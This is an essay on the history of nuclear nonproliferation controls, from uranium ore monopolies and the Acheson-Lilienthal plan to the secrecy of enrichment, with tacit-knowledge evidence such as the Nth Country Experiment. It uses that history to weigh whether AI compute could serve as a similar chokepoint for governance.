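# Fissile-material controls in nuclear nonproliferation and the case for treating AI compute the same way

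## What do a nuclear weapon and an AI model each require?

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states or to terrorists. Nine states have them today. The basic physics has been public for decades, so governments have put much of their effort into controlling fissile material (the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and the plants that produce it. The best-known result is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary group of exporting governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test. Some AI researchers now propose similar controls on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case at length and includes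 an appendix on the analogy between compute and uranium.

Both approaches start from the problem that knowledge of how to make something dangerous can't be taken back once it has spread. The only things left to control are the materials, machines and skilled people needed to make it, and not all of these are worth controlling. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 background paper for Congress from the US Office of Technology Assessment, treats a step as a point of control if a newcomer would find it slow or difficult without outside help, but not if it relies on common equipment and know-how.

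### The weapon and its material

A state that wants a nuclear weapon needs a design, fissile material, people with the right skills and a means of delivery. The Carnegie Endowment's *Going Nuclear* (2001) also lists the non-nuclear components and checking that everything works together. According to Carnegie, most states could design an early type of bomb, but a reliable military weapon takes a funded technical team. The non-nuclear parts are difficult too. Iraq worked on them for several years before the 1991 Gulf War and had not succeeded. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that a few veterans of the Soviet programme could save a new programme years of work by steering it away from ideas that fail.

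The material is still the hardest part. The same office called it "the greatest single obstacle" for most countries. It estimated that the cheapest programme it could describe would cost about $200 million at the prices of the time. That programme would be built in the open, free of international controls, and would make one bomb a year. A larger secret programme could cost 10 to 50 times as much and might still fail or be discovered.

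Enrichment, one of two ways to produce fissile material, raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. Of the two main isotopes in natural uranium, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, and it makes up about 0.7% of the total. Almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes are chemically identical, so a plant has to separate them by mass, which differs by little more than 1%. Present-day plants turn the uranium into a gas and pass it through banks of fast-spinning centrifuges, which slightly separate the lighter and heavier molecules.

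What uranium can be used for depends on how far it is enriched. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than 5%, according to the appendix on fissile materials by Frieß, Kütt and colleagues in Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20%, and weapons-grade material is usually above 90%. Despite the gap in percentages, making reactor fuel takes most of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the industry's trade body, one tonne of natural uranium yields 120 to 130 kg of power-reactor fuel or, if the operator keeps enriching it, 5.6 kg of weapons-grade material. By the time the fuel is ready, the plant has already discarded about seven-eighths of the original uranium, so there is little left to process and further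 enrichment takes comparatively little work. The association gives this as the reason governments treat enrichment plants as sensitive, even when every customer is a power company.

The other route is reprocessing. When uranium-238 sits in a reactor, it absorbs neutrons and some of it turns into plutonium. The plutonium stays in the used fuel, which is intensely radioactive, until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically. It makes up about 1% of the heavy metal in used fuel from the most common type of power reactor. Weapon designers prefer plutonium from fuel that has spent only a short time in the reactor, but Frieß and colleagues describe plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel as weapon-usable too. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that it could be used in a crude weapon, but noted that states seeking weapons had gone to great lengths to make purer plutonium.

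A country that wants only electricity may still need to enrich uranium, because most of the world's reactors cannot run on natural uranium. The case for reprocessing is more debatable. A reactor uses about 5% of its fuel's energy potential before operators must replace the fuel, according to a 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper on nuclear recycling. Reprocessing recovers uranium and plutonium that can go into new fuel, and advocates point to the energy still left in them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel*. Reprocessing also reduces the volume of the most radioactive waste. But only a few countries have ever adopted it, and the World Nuclear Association's *Fuel Recycling* puts fuel made with recovered plutonium at almost 5% of the new fuel in use.

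Frieß and colleagues list civilian reprocessing plants in France, Russia, China and the United States, and one in Japan that its owner plans to start in 2027. The two French units alone have a design capacity of 2,000 tonnes of used fuel a year. Klyman and Piliero (2024) are therefore wrong to include reprocessing when they write in *AI and the A-bomb* that reprocessing and enrichment to bomb grade "have no peaceful purpose". They are nearly right about bomb-grade uranium, which power stations don't use, though some research reactors and naval vessels do.

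The world's stocks of fissile material include both military and civilian material. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), compiled by an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Nearly nine-tenths of the uranium was in weapons or available for them, while about three-quarters of the plutonium, or 430 tonnes, was not available for weapons. Some of that plutonium is surplus from old arsenals, but Britain, France, Russia and Japan together account for roughly 327 tonnes of civil plutonium.

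An enrichment plant that serves power stations makes a product that can't be used directly in a bomb, but the danger is that the plant could also make weapon-usable material. A civil reprocessing plant produces such material in normal operation. In both cases the civil programme creates a military option, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US nonprofit, calls the dual-use dilemma of the fuel cycle. The National Academies' *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* notes that a country that builds its own enrichment or reprocessing plants to secure its fuel supply also acquires the means to make material for weapons.

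### What goes into an AI model

The AI models now in wide use are neural networks, very large mathematical functions that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The worry is that the most capable models could help people do serious harm, for example with biological weapons or mass surveillance, or could cause harm that nobody intended. Sastry and colleagues list data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs needed to build a model, and add the skilled people who combine them.

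Algorithms here means the code that sets the network's structure and how it learns. The data it learns from consists of text, images, recordings and, increasingly, examples that people write or grade for training. People's contribution is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the hardware budget. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from a new idea in a 2017 project that used about as much data and compute as earlier work.

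Developers use compute in two different phases. In training, the developer starts with a network whose internal numbers, the weights, are more or less random. The network makes a prediction, such as the next word of a sentence. The training program compares the prediction with the real next word, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Each adjustment is simple arithmetic, and engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The most advanced models require so many operations that developers need thousands of AI chips wired together in a data centre. The developer then adjusts the trained model to make it useful and well behaved. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that this stage typically took much less compute than the initial training.

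Inference means running the finished model, whose weights no longer change. To answer a user's question, the chips carry out one pass of arithmetic for each word or fragment of the answer. A single reply takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service produces billions of replies, so the total is large. Sastry and colleagues judge that inference uses most AI compute, and they cite an older estimate from Amazon's cloud business that put it at 90% of the company's workload. The compute a service needs depends on the size of the model and how many copies its operator runs at once.

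A developer ends up with two valuable things, the chips and the model's weights. The chips are physical goods that sit in a building and draw power, and only one company can use a chip at a time. Training does not use them up, so they can later train another model or run inference. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and the original owner still has them afterwards. Because they contain the result of all the training compute, anyone who obtains them can skip the training run and needs only enough chips for inference. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify.

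Klyman and Piliero think the nuclear analogy misleads more often than it helps, but they accept one similarity: neither a bomb nor a large AI model can be made without finite physical inputs. That is a reason to look for a control point among the inputs, though it does not show which input, if any, would work as one.

### Five tests of a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a necessary input that few can supply and that those few can withhold or monitor. Sastry and colleagues base their case for compute partly on its importance to the most advanced models and partly on four properties: outsiders can detect it, its holders can exclude others from it, people can measure it, and few firms make it. The five tests below, all matters of degree, cover much of the same ground, but the last differs in a way that matters.

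1. The input is necessary. If a maker can do without it, or can put something else in its place, then controlling it inconveniences honest buyers and stops nobody. Supercomputers are an example from the nuclear field itself. The Office of Technology Assessment found that a first-generation weapon did not require them, and concluded that strict limits on their export would matter very little beside limits on the technology for producing fissile material.

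2. Few can supply it. With four sellers, an agreement among governments can cover the market; with four hundred, somebody will always sell. Commercial enrichment is a market of the concentrated sort. By the World Nuclear Association's count, Russia's Rosatom, the European firm Urenco, China's CNNC and France's Orano held more than 99% of world capacity in 2022. Customers feel the effect. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that year, many Western power companies tried to move away from Russian supply, yet US reactor operators still bought 20% of their enrichment from Russia in 2024, according to official figures that Power Magazine reports.

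3. Its holders can withhold it. Economists call such a good excludable. A pharmacist can decline to hand over a prescription drug, and the customer leaves without it. The pharmacist has no such power over the drug's chemical formula once a journal has printed it. This test is separate from the number of suppliers, because a thing can have a single maker and still be impossible to hold back after the first copy gets out.

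4. Others can detect its movement. Here detection has to mean more than seeing a truck or a building. The observer must also be able to tell what the sight means. Chemical weapons show how this can go wrong. Many of their ingredients also go into medicines and pesticides, civilian chemical plants outnumber nuclear facilities by hundreds to one, and much of the equipment looks the same whatever its owner intends. An inspector can know about every shipment into such a plant and still not know whether there is anything to worry about.

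5. The amount needed stays roughly fixed. Any control has to set a quantity below which it leaves people alone, and that quantity goes out of date if makers learn to do more with less. Household lighting is a familiar case. A room that once took a 60-watt bulb now gets the same light from an LED of about 9 watts. An inspector who looked for brightly lit rooms by their electricity use, with a limit set in the days of the old bulbs, would now miss nearly all of them, although the meters were as accurate as ever. This is where the list departs from that of Sastry and colleagues, whose corresponding property is that people can measure compute. An input can be perfectly measurable while the amount that matters shrinks every year.

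## How far did knowledge of weapon design spread?

The US government made the first big disclosure about the atomic bomb in August 1945, within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It published an official history of the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, by the physicist Henry Smyth. Officials wanted an informed public debate about the weapon and hoped to prevent wilder speculation. The British government, which was more cautious, was alarmed.

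Smyth kept to general terms, according to *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi 1995, reprinted in MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*). He explained the military importance of fission, outlined how the factories had made the fissile material, and gave the basic principle of one of the two wartime weapons but left out the other. He also said little about the chemistry and machining of plutonium, which Dennis counts among the project's real secrets in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in the CIA's journal.

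The most valuable information for a foreign government was probably that an atomic bomb worked. During the war the German and Soviet governments had both doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify spending on the American scale, and Hiroshima ended that doubt. Smyth also reported that the American project had made both uranium and plutonium for weapons. A newcomer could therefore concentrate on one and avoid the expense of pursuing both, which MacKenzie and Spinardi think helped the early Soviet programme considerably.

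The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the wartime collaboration with Britain and created a special class of secret called restricted data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept. The 1954 definition covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of fissile material and on its use to generate energy, unless officials have declassified them. Restricted data are usually described as "born classified", because the government treats a new idea about weapon design as secret from the moment somebody has it, whereas an ordinary government secret begins when an official classifies a document.

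The Act came too late for the most damaging leak. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, had given a courier in Santa Fe a description of the bomb with a detailed diagram. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, was already working on his own design, but he and his colleagues decided it was safer to copy one known to work. Even with Stalin's full backing, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans. Khariton recalled that the material from Fuchs "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work". Officials questioned his initial request for 70 people to staff the design centre, but he eventually needed many times that number.

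Besides documents, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. After the war they wrote a manual from memory, hoping to reproduce the American bomb without repeating the American work. The first plan for a British atomic research establishment, covering both reactors and weapons, provided for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, excluding industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon. The British never built a copy of the American bomb because they changed the design twice during development.

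France seems to have developed its design alone. China had a Soviet promise of a prototype bomb, which Moscow broke. When the Soviet advisers went home in 1960, two weapon designers among them left behind some shredded papers that the Chinese could still read. MacKenzie and Spinardi give approximate dates for each programme:

| Country | Work began | First explosion | Known help with design |
|---|---|---|---|
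| United States | 1942 | 1945 | First programme |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | Documents from Fuchs |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | None found |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | Remains of Soviet papers |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | Uncertain |

The secrecy rules stopped none of the five countries that followed the United States. The rules may have delayed some of these countries, Britain most of all, but it is hard to say by how much, because even the programmes with inside information had to repeat most of the work.

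### The Nth Country Experiment

After France's first test in 1960, analysts in Washington began to speak of the "Nth country problem", meaning that some unknown number of further states might get the bomb. Nobody knew how hard it would be for them to design one. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, the second American weapons laboratory, set out to measure the difficulty. According to a declassified document quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory wanted to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified technology. The physicists were to imagine that they worked for a small country that wanted a few weapons powerful enough to change its relations with other states.

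Three young physicists with new doctorates took part. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started in the spring of 1964, Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left for a regular job at the laboratory in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtained and published the surviving papers, the physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and technical help on an unclassified basis, but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because the managers feared that a weapon designer's raised eyebrow might reveal which of their ideas was right. The three still needed high security clearances, since anything they came up with would be secret by law.

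The laboratory expected the work to take a year. Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966 and staged a "hypothetical test" in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. They then briefed government agencies, and learned whether the design would have worked only after their final briefing, at Livermore. James Frank, a veteran designer who edited the summary report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its explosive force would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's.

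This was a judgement about a design that nobody built. Outsiders can't check it, because the National Security Archive received the report in 1995 with its bibliography, its conclusions and most of the design cut out. The censors also removed most of a critique by two reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain. The Nuclear Museum takes the critique as a sign that some experts were less confident than the participants. One legible passage suggests that the experiment may have overstated how hard it is to design a weapon. The physicists chose a harder kind of weapon partly because it was more interesting, though by their own account they could have finished a simpler one much sooner. Eby and Germain pointed out that a government might care more about quick results.

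Other features of the experiment made the task look easier than it would be for a real country. Asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory had picked the three by strict standards, and he put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had an up-to-date computing centre and did not have to find any plutonium. An appendix to their report estimated that making plutonium would cost the imaginary country about $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, and then some $10 million a year for fuel and the wages of several hundred people. It described plutonium production as the major expense of the weapon.

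Two or three people could do the design work in a few years, mostly in a library, but producing the fissile material required an industry. The participants thought this was true only of atomic bombs. They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb, which is far more powerful, without testing it.

### The Progressive case

The hydrogen bomb was also the subject of the only case in which an American court had to decide whether secrecy law could stop a magazine from publishing an article. Early in 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin. The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that parts of it were restricted data and offered to help rewrite them. The magazine declined and the government sued. Judge Robert Warren blocked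 publication on 9 March and granted a preliminary injunction later that month in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), in the US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin.

The editors argued that everything in the article was already public, that other countries had the information or could get it, and that Americans needed to see how little protection secrecy gave them. The government answered that much of it was not public and, more boldly, that information from public sources can become secret when someone compiles it. Warren did not have to rely on the second claim alone, because he found ideas in the article that he could not find in print. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had published on the hydrogen bomb, had told him the same in an affidavit.

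Warren worried that the article might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by avoiding dead ends. He recalled that in the late 1930s a French team had left a seemingly elementary idea out of its equations for a chain reaction, and that no nuclear physicist had noticed for about a year. He did not think the article alone would let anyone build a bomb, because that would take a large and sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists. As he wrote, "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." Still, he reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press in a way that others could later repair, while wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war.

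One of his supporting arguments is weak. He observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, 26 years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information was not easy to get. But a hydrogen bomb needs an atomic bomb to set it off, and by 1979 India was the only other country that had openly exploded any nuclear device. Nearly every state without a hydrogen bomb was stuck at a much earlier stage, for reasons unrelated to Morland's subject.

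The injunction held the information back only briefly. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. Other newspapers then published the secret and the government gave up, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and no appeals court ruled on whether it was constitutional.

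This was worse for the government than losing quietly, because its lawsuit drew attention to an article in a small magazine and, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, amounted to official confirmation of some of Morland's guesses. When people can work out a secret for themselves, an official who objects to a guess reveals that it is a good one. Warren was right that a delay can be worth having even if the secret eventually gets out, but in this case the lawsuit probably made it get out sooner.

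### Material or skill?

If a competent group can find or work out a weapon design, the obvious next step is to guard the fissile material. *Nuclear theft* (Willrich and Taylor, 1974), a report to the Ford Foundation's Energy Policy Project, made that case for the civil nuclear industry. Theodore Taylor, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos, argued that the knowledge, instruments and other parts needed for a crude weapon were readily available, so a group with fissile material could make one. He thought even some forms of the material handled by the power industry would be suitable. A thief who robbed a plant or a lorry might therefore get past the only serious obstacle without the industry a state needs to produce the material.

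The journalist John McPhee brought Taylor's warnings to a wide public, and the National Security Archive still held in 2025 that material is the main barrier. Taylor's claim that the rest is easy met more resistance. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, dismissed the idea that someone could secretly develop a nuclear explosive in a garage as a myth.

MacKenzie and Spinardi developed the fullest version of the objection. They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing, usually beside someone who already knows how. Riding a bicycle is the standard example. If building a weapon takes a lot of tacit knowledge, people with a complete set of drawings still have much of the job to do.

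Some of the evidence comes from work on the first bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 18 scientists, 20 assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. The theory had been in reasonable shape from the start, and much of the extra work went into practical problems that the physicists had expected to be simple.

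MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer models are not sufficient without judgement, and that a new recruit with a good physics degree needs five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook but gave up.

The Soviet and British attempts at copying were slow. Pakistan later received a proven design from China, according to US officials, and still took several years to master it. An American official remarked that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq had money, plenty of computing power and a good collection of the open literature, and it bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western firms. By 1991 it had at least five designs on paper but had not built a bomb. Inspectors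 found that it was short of skilled people for both weapon work and uranium enrichment.

Dennis also cites the Livermore laboratory, which opened in 1952 with access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos. Its first two weapons failed, and after one test the tower that held the device was still standing. He concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge won't stop a determined programme but will make it slower and more expensive and cause more early failures, which gives other governments time to act. Libya had arranged to buy a complete weapons system from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but Dennis doubts that it had anyone who could have used it.

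The slowness is well documented, but its cause is harder to establish. Livermore failed partly because its designers had deliberately tried something new, so the episode is weaker evidence about copying than Dennis suggests. Some of the designers who told MacKenzie and Spinardi that judgement mattered were resisting a ban on nuclear tests, so they had an interest in saying so. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that colleagues who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement. They also concede that the first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have succeeded, which is evidence against the view that the skill hardly spreads at all.

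The most serious problem is that almost every programme had to make its own fissile material while it worked on the weapon, so we can't tell from the dates how long the design would have taken a team that already had the material. The size of the teams is a poor guide too. At the peak, 45,000 people were building the American plutonium reactors at Hanford. With so much invested in a few kilograms, no manager was going to risk wasting them to save money on the design. Governments also wanted their first bomb to lead to a better one. A staff of thousands may therefore reflect a cautious state's spending choices much more than the minimum that a crude weapon requires.

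In a later analysis that he signed with others, Taylor still held that terrorists with fissile material could build a weapon, but he put much more weight on the knowledge they would need. The group wrote that experts in several separate fields would have to take part directly. In their view, published descriptions of the chemical and metalworking steps were straightforward, but the work was unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done it before. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that they can't rule out a low-skill route to a crude bomb, because as far as anyone knows nobody has tried one. It remains in dispute how large and experienced a terrorist group would have to be, and the historical record can't settle this because it consists of states that wanted dependable arsenals.

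Some tacit knowledge also gets built into ordinary equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA that once needed a technician with "golden hands" and is now done by a machine that laboratories buy. Skill can also come from a civil nuclear industry or a hired specialist. Skill can be lost too. MacKenzie and Spinardi, who were mainly interested in disarmament, suggested that after a gap of perhaps two generations a country would have to reinvent much of the craft. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as part of dismantling a weapons programme for good.

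To build a weapon from a published design, a state still needs fissile material and people who can work with it. A file of model weights, by contrast, runs on suitable chips without its new owner having to learn the developer's craft. The two nuclear barriers overlap, because enrichment and reprocessing plants also need experienced people, as Iraq discovered, although knowledge of centrifuges has spread too. Material is easier for a government to control than skill, since an inspector can weigh plutonium and seal a store, but engineers take what they have learned with them when they leave. MacKenzie and Spinardi complain that policy has concentrated on material and neglected skill, perhaps because material is so concrete. That is a good reason to focus on material when writing a rule that has to be enforceable.

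## Why did controls settle on enrichment and reprocessing?

Uranium passes through a mine, a refinery and usually a reactor or an enrichment plant before it can contribute to a bomb, so a government that wants to guard it has to choose where. American officials tried several points of control over about thirty years, starting with the mine because every route to a weapon begins there.

### Buying up the ore

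General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted uranium for his own factories and wanted to keep it from other countries, especially the Soviet Union. To find out where it was, his staff first went through tens of thousands of documents, mostly in foreign languages, and gathered information on more than fifty countries, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy mineral rights. To hide the cost from Congress, the Manhattan Project paid tens of millions of dollars into Groves's personal bank account.

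In 1945 the Belgian government granted the Trust exclusive rights to the output of the Shinkolobwe mine in the Congo. The State Department's *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs*, a diplomatic letter, describes a contract for ore containing about 3.44 million pounds (1,560 tonnes) of uranium oxide. By the end of that year the Trust seemed close to a monopoly. Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, told the Secretary of War that the Trust's group of nations controlled 97% of the output of the countries then producing uranium.

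The rest of his letter was less reassuring. The group had 60% of the large, poorer deposits that companies could soon develop, all of it in South Africa, and Sweden had the other 40%. In ten years or more, if a government mined regardless of cost, the group would have only 35% of the large low-grade deposits, and the Soviet Union and Argentina would have the rest. Groves thought it was impossible to control all the world's uranium.

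He also assumed that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium, roughly a fifteenth of what the Belgian contract covered. A rival could therefore manage with a tiny share of the world's ore, and the 97% figure was little help in judging whether it would find that share.

When Germany invaded in June 1941, the Soviet Union had no significant means of mining uranium and had found no promising deposits, according to Physics Today. Groves thought Soviet ore would probably stay in the ground "unless costs of production are completely disregarded". He described the geology fairly, but Stalin's government was willing to pay. It sent geologists across the country and invested heavily in remote mines, though most of the early ore came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia. By 1948 the Soviet Union had enough uranium for industrial-scale enrichment, and it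 tested a bomb the next year.

Small countries also found ways around the policy. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had been in charge of international relations at France's atomic energy commission, describes the case of a Norwegian research reactor in *International Co-operation in the Nuclear Field Past, Present and Prospects* (1978). Norway began the reactor after the war, expecting to find uranium at home, but was disappointed. In 1950 Gunnar Randers, who was in charge of construction, asked the French for uranium. They had found some ore and did not belong to the Anglo-American arrangement. Frédéric Joliot, France's leading nuclear scientist, thought Randers had nowhere else to go and set harsh terms.

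Randers could turn to the Netherlands, which had bought about ten tonnes of uranium in 1939 on a professor's advice and hidden it throughout the war. Norway and the Netherlands agreed to build the reactor together. France then offered to join on better terms, but Washington advised against it. Britain, a founder of the ore monopoly, purified the Dutch uranium because it preferred that to a project led by France. The ten tonnes were enough for the reactor, which was ready in 1951.

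According to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the United States gave up trying to monopolise uranium ore when officials realised that a monopoly was politically unrealistic and that uranium occurred in many more places than they had known. The chapter finds no demonstrable effect of American secrecy and monopoly on the Soviet programme. The ore policy may have made that programme more expensive and perhaps slowed it somewhat. Ore was a poor chokepoint, since it had looked scarce only because hardly anyone had searched for it before the war.

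### The 1946 plan for an international owner

While Groves was buying ore, the American, British and Canadian governments publicly committed themselves to international control of atomic energy. Early in 1946 a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, working for a committee under Dean Acheson, drew up a plan for it. This plan, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

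The board unanimously concluded that the most popular proposal of the time would not be a sufficient safeguard. Under it, nations would promise not to make bombs, develop atomic energy as they liked, and let inspectors check that they kept the promise. Peaceful and military work follow the same steps for much of the way, so an inspector in a national plant would have to judge how the owner intended to use the product. One enrichment plant of the type then in use would need an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments.

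The board also doubted that capable people would want to be inspectors, since the job consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research would fall behind the people they were watching, and would not recognise a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Above all, a nation that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed taking some activities away from nations altogether. They thought this was feasible because making nuclear explosives depended on uranium, the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more common metal, can be turned into a nuclear explosive only with a fair amount of uranium. The consultants expected prospectors to find many more deposits but believed that rich ones occurred only under special geological conditions.

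It then classed as dangerous any activity that solved, or could solve after small alterations, one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in suitable quantity and quality, and turning these into weapons. An Atomic Development Authority, answerable to all nations, would own and run everything in the dangerous category and license most of the rest.

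| Activity | Who would carry it out |
|---|---|
| Mining and refining uranium | The Authority |
| Enrichment | The Authority |
| Running reactors that make plutonium, and extracting it | The Authority |
| Research on atomic explosives | The Authority |
| Running power reactors on "denatured" fuel | Nations and companies, under licence and with frequent visits |
| Running small research reactors | Nations and companies, under licence and with light inspection |
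| Using radioactive tracers in medicine and science | Nations and companies |

A monopoly would make cheating much easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, an inspector who found anyone else's mine would have found a violation, without having to establish whether the mine was for peaceful purposes. The section reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal." The same reasoning applied to enrichment plants. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

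"Denatured" fuel was uranium-235 or plutonium that the Authority had mixed with an additive that made it unusable in bombs but not in reactors. The board admitted that a country could remove the additive, but thought this would take a large plant and a lot of skill. It estimated that a country that seized the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. Denaturing works for uranium but not for plutonium, since even the plutonium in ordinary used fuel can be used in weapons.

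The American government took a version of the scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in 1946. Diplomats discussed it at almost 200 meetings over two years, by Goldschmidt's count, and gave up in the spring of 1948. The dispute was over whether the United States would keep its bombs until international control was complete, as it proposed, or all nuclear weapons would be abolished before control began, as the Soviet Union wanted.

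The plan to survey uranium made the disagreement worse. According to an account from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded later to promote and inspect civil nuclear work, the Authority's first task was to make a world inventory of uranium. Foreigners would have entered the Soviet Union to look for it long before the Americans had to surrender a weapon. Moscow saw this as giving up its secrecy immediately in return for a promise that the Americans would disarm later.

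The plan failed, but its classification was sound. The board had identified enrichment and the extraction of plutonium as dangerous even in peaceful hands, and later governments came back to both. It also saw that enrichment might become harder to monitor. The board thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use enormous amounts of power, like those at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but warned that this was "not a law of nature". Centrifuges later made it possible to enrich uranium in smaller plants that used much less power.

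### Atoms for Peace

Secrecy was the only control left, and by the early 1950s it was failing. The Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, and other European countries were starting civil programmes without American help. President Eisenhower changed course in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, offering to cooperate with countries that wanted nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act then allowed American suppliers to export reactors, materials and know-how under government control. Buyers promised peaceful use, and American inspectors could check that they kept to it.

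SIPRI calls the new policy selective secrecy because Washington still refused to share enrichment technology. A national enrichment plant posed an obvious military risk. It would also free its owner from having to buy American fuel, and the United States expected buyers' dependence on that fuel to give it influence over how they used their reactors.

Reprocessing got much less protection than enrichment. Governments lifted most of the remaining scientific secrecy at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. Goldschmidt, one of seven people who advised the UN secretary-general on the conference programme, recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Bertrand Goldschmidt* (1986) that the papers covered whatever each country was ready to disclose, starting with the ore. His 1978 paper names enrichment as the only field that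 stayed secret, so any competent team could now study the chemistry of extracting plutonium.

European governments went further and shared practical experience. Thirteen countries built a joint reprocessing plant, Eurochemic, at Mol in Belgium, which ran for nearly ten years until 1974. Only France had experience with reprocessing, and one purpose of the project was to teach the other partners. Goldschmidt remembered that nobody raised political difficulties at the time, although by 1978 governments regarded reprocessing as one of the most sensitive steps.

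The refusal to share enrichment, the half of the policy that survived, slowed other countries down. When France asked Britain for help with an enrichment plant in 1954, the United States objected, citing a wartime agreement, and the talks collapsed. When France proposed a joint European plant, the United States offered Western Europe enriched uranium so cheaply that the plan lost its appeal. Low prices may have done more than secrecy to slow other countries, since a country that can buy fuel cheaply has little reason to spend heavily on making it.

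But France, like Britain before it, had already turned to plutonium for its first bomb. Both made their plutonium in reactors that ran on natural uranium, so neither needed enrichment yet. France still decided in 1960 to build its own enrichment plant, and finished it by 1967. China used highly enriched uranium in its first test in 1964. The Soviet Union had begun building China an enrichment plant but ended its nuclear assistance in 1959, and China completed the plant alone. SIPRI describes the experience as traumatic for Moscow, which stopped exporting enrichment technology. This helps to explain why Soviet officials later negotiated with the Americans to restrict nuclear trade in the middle of the Cold War.

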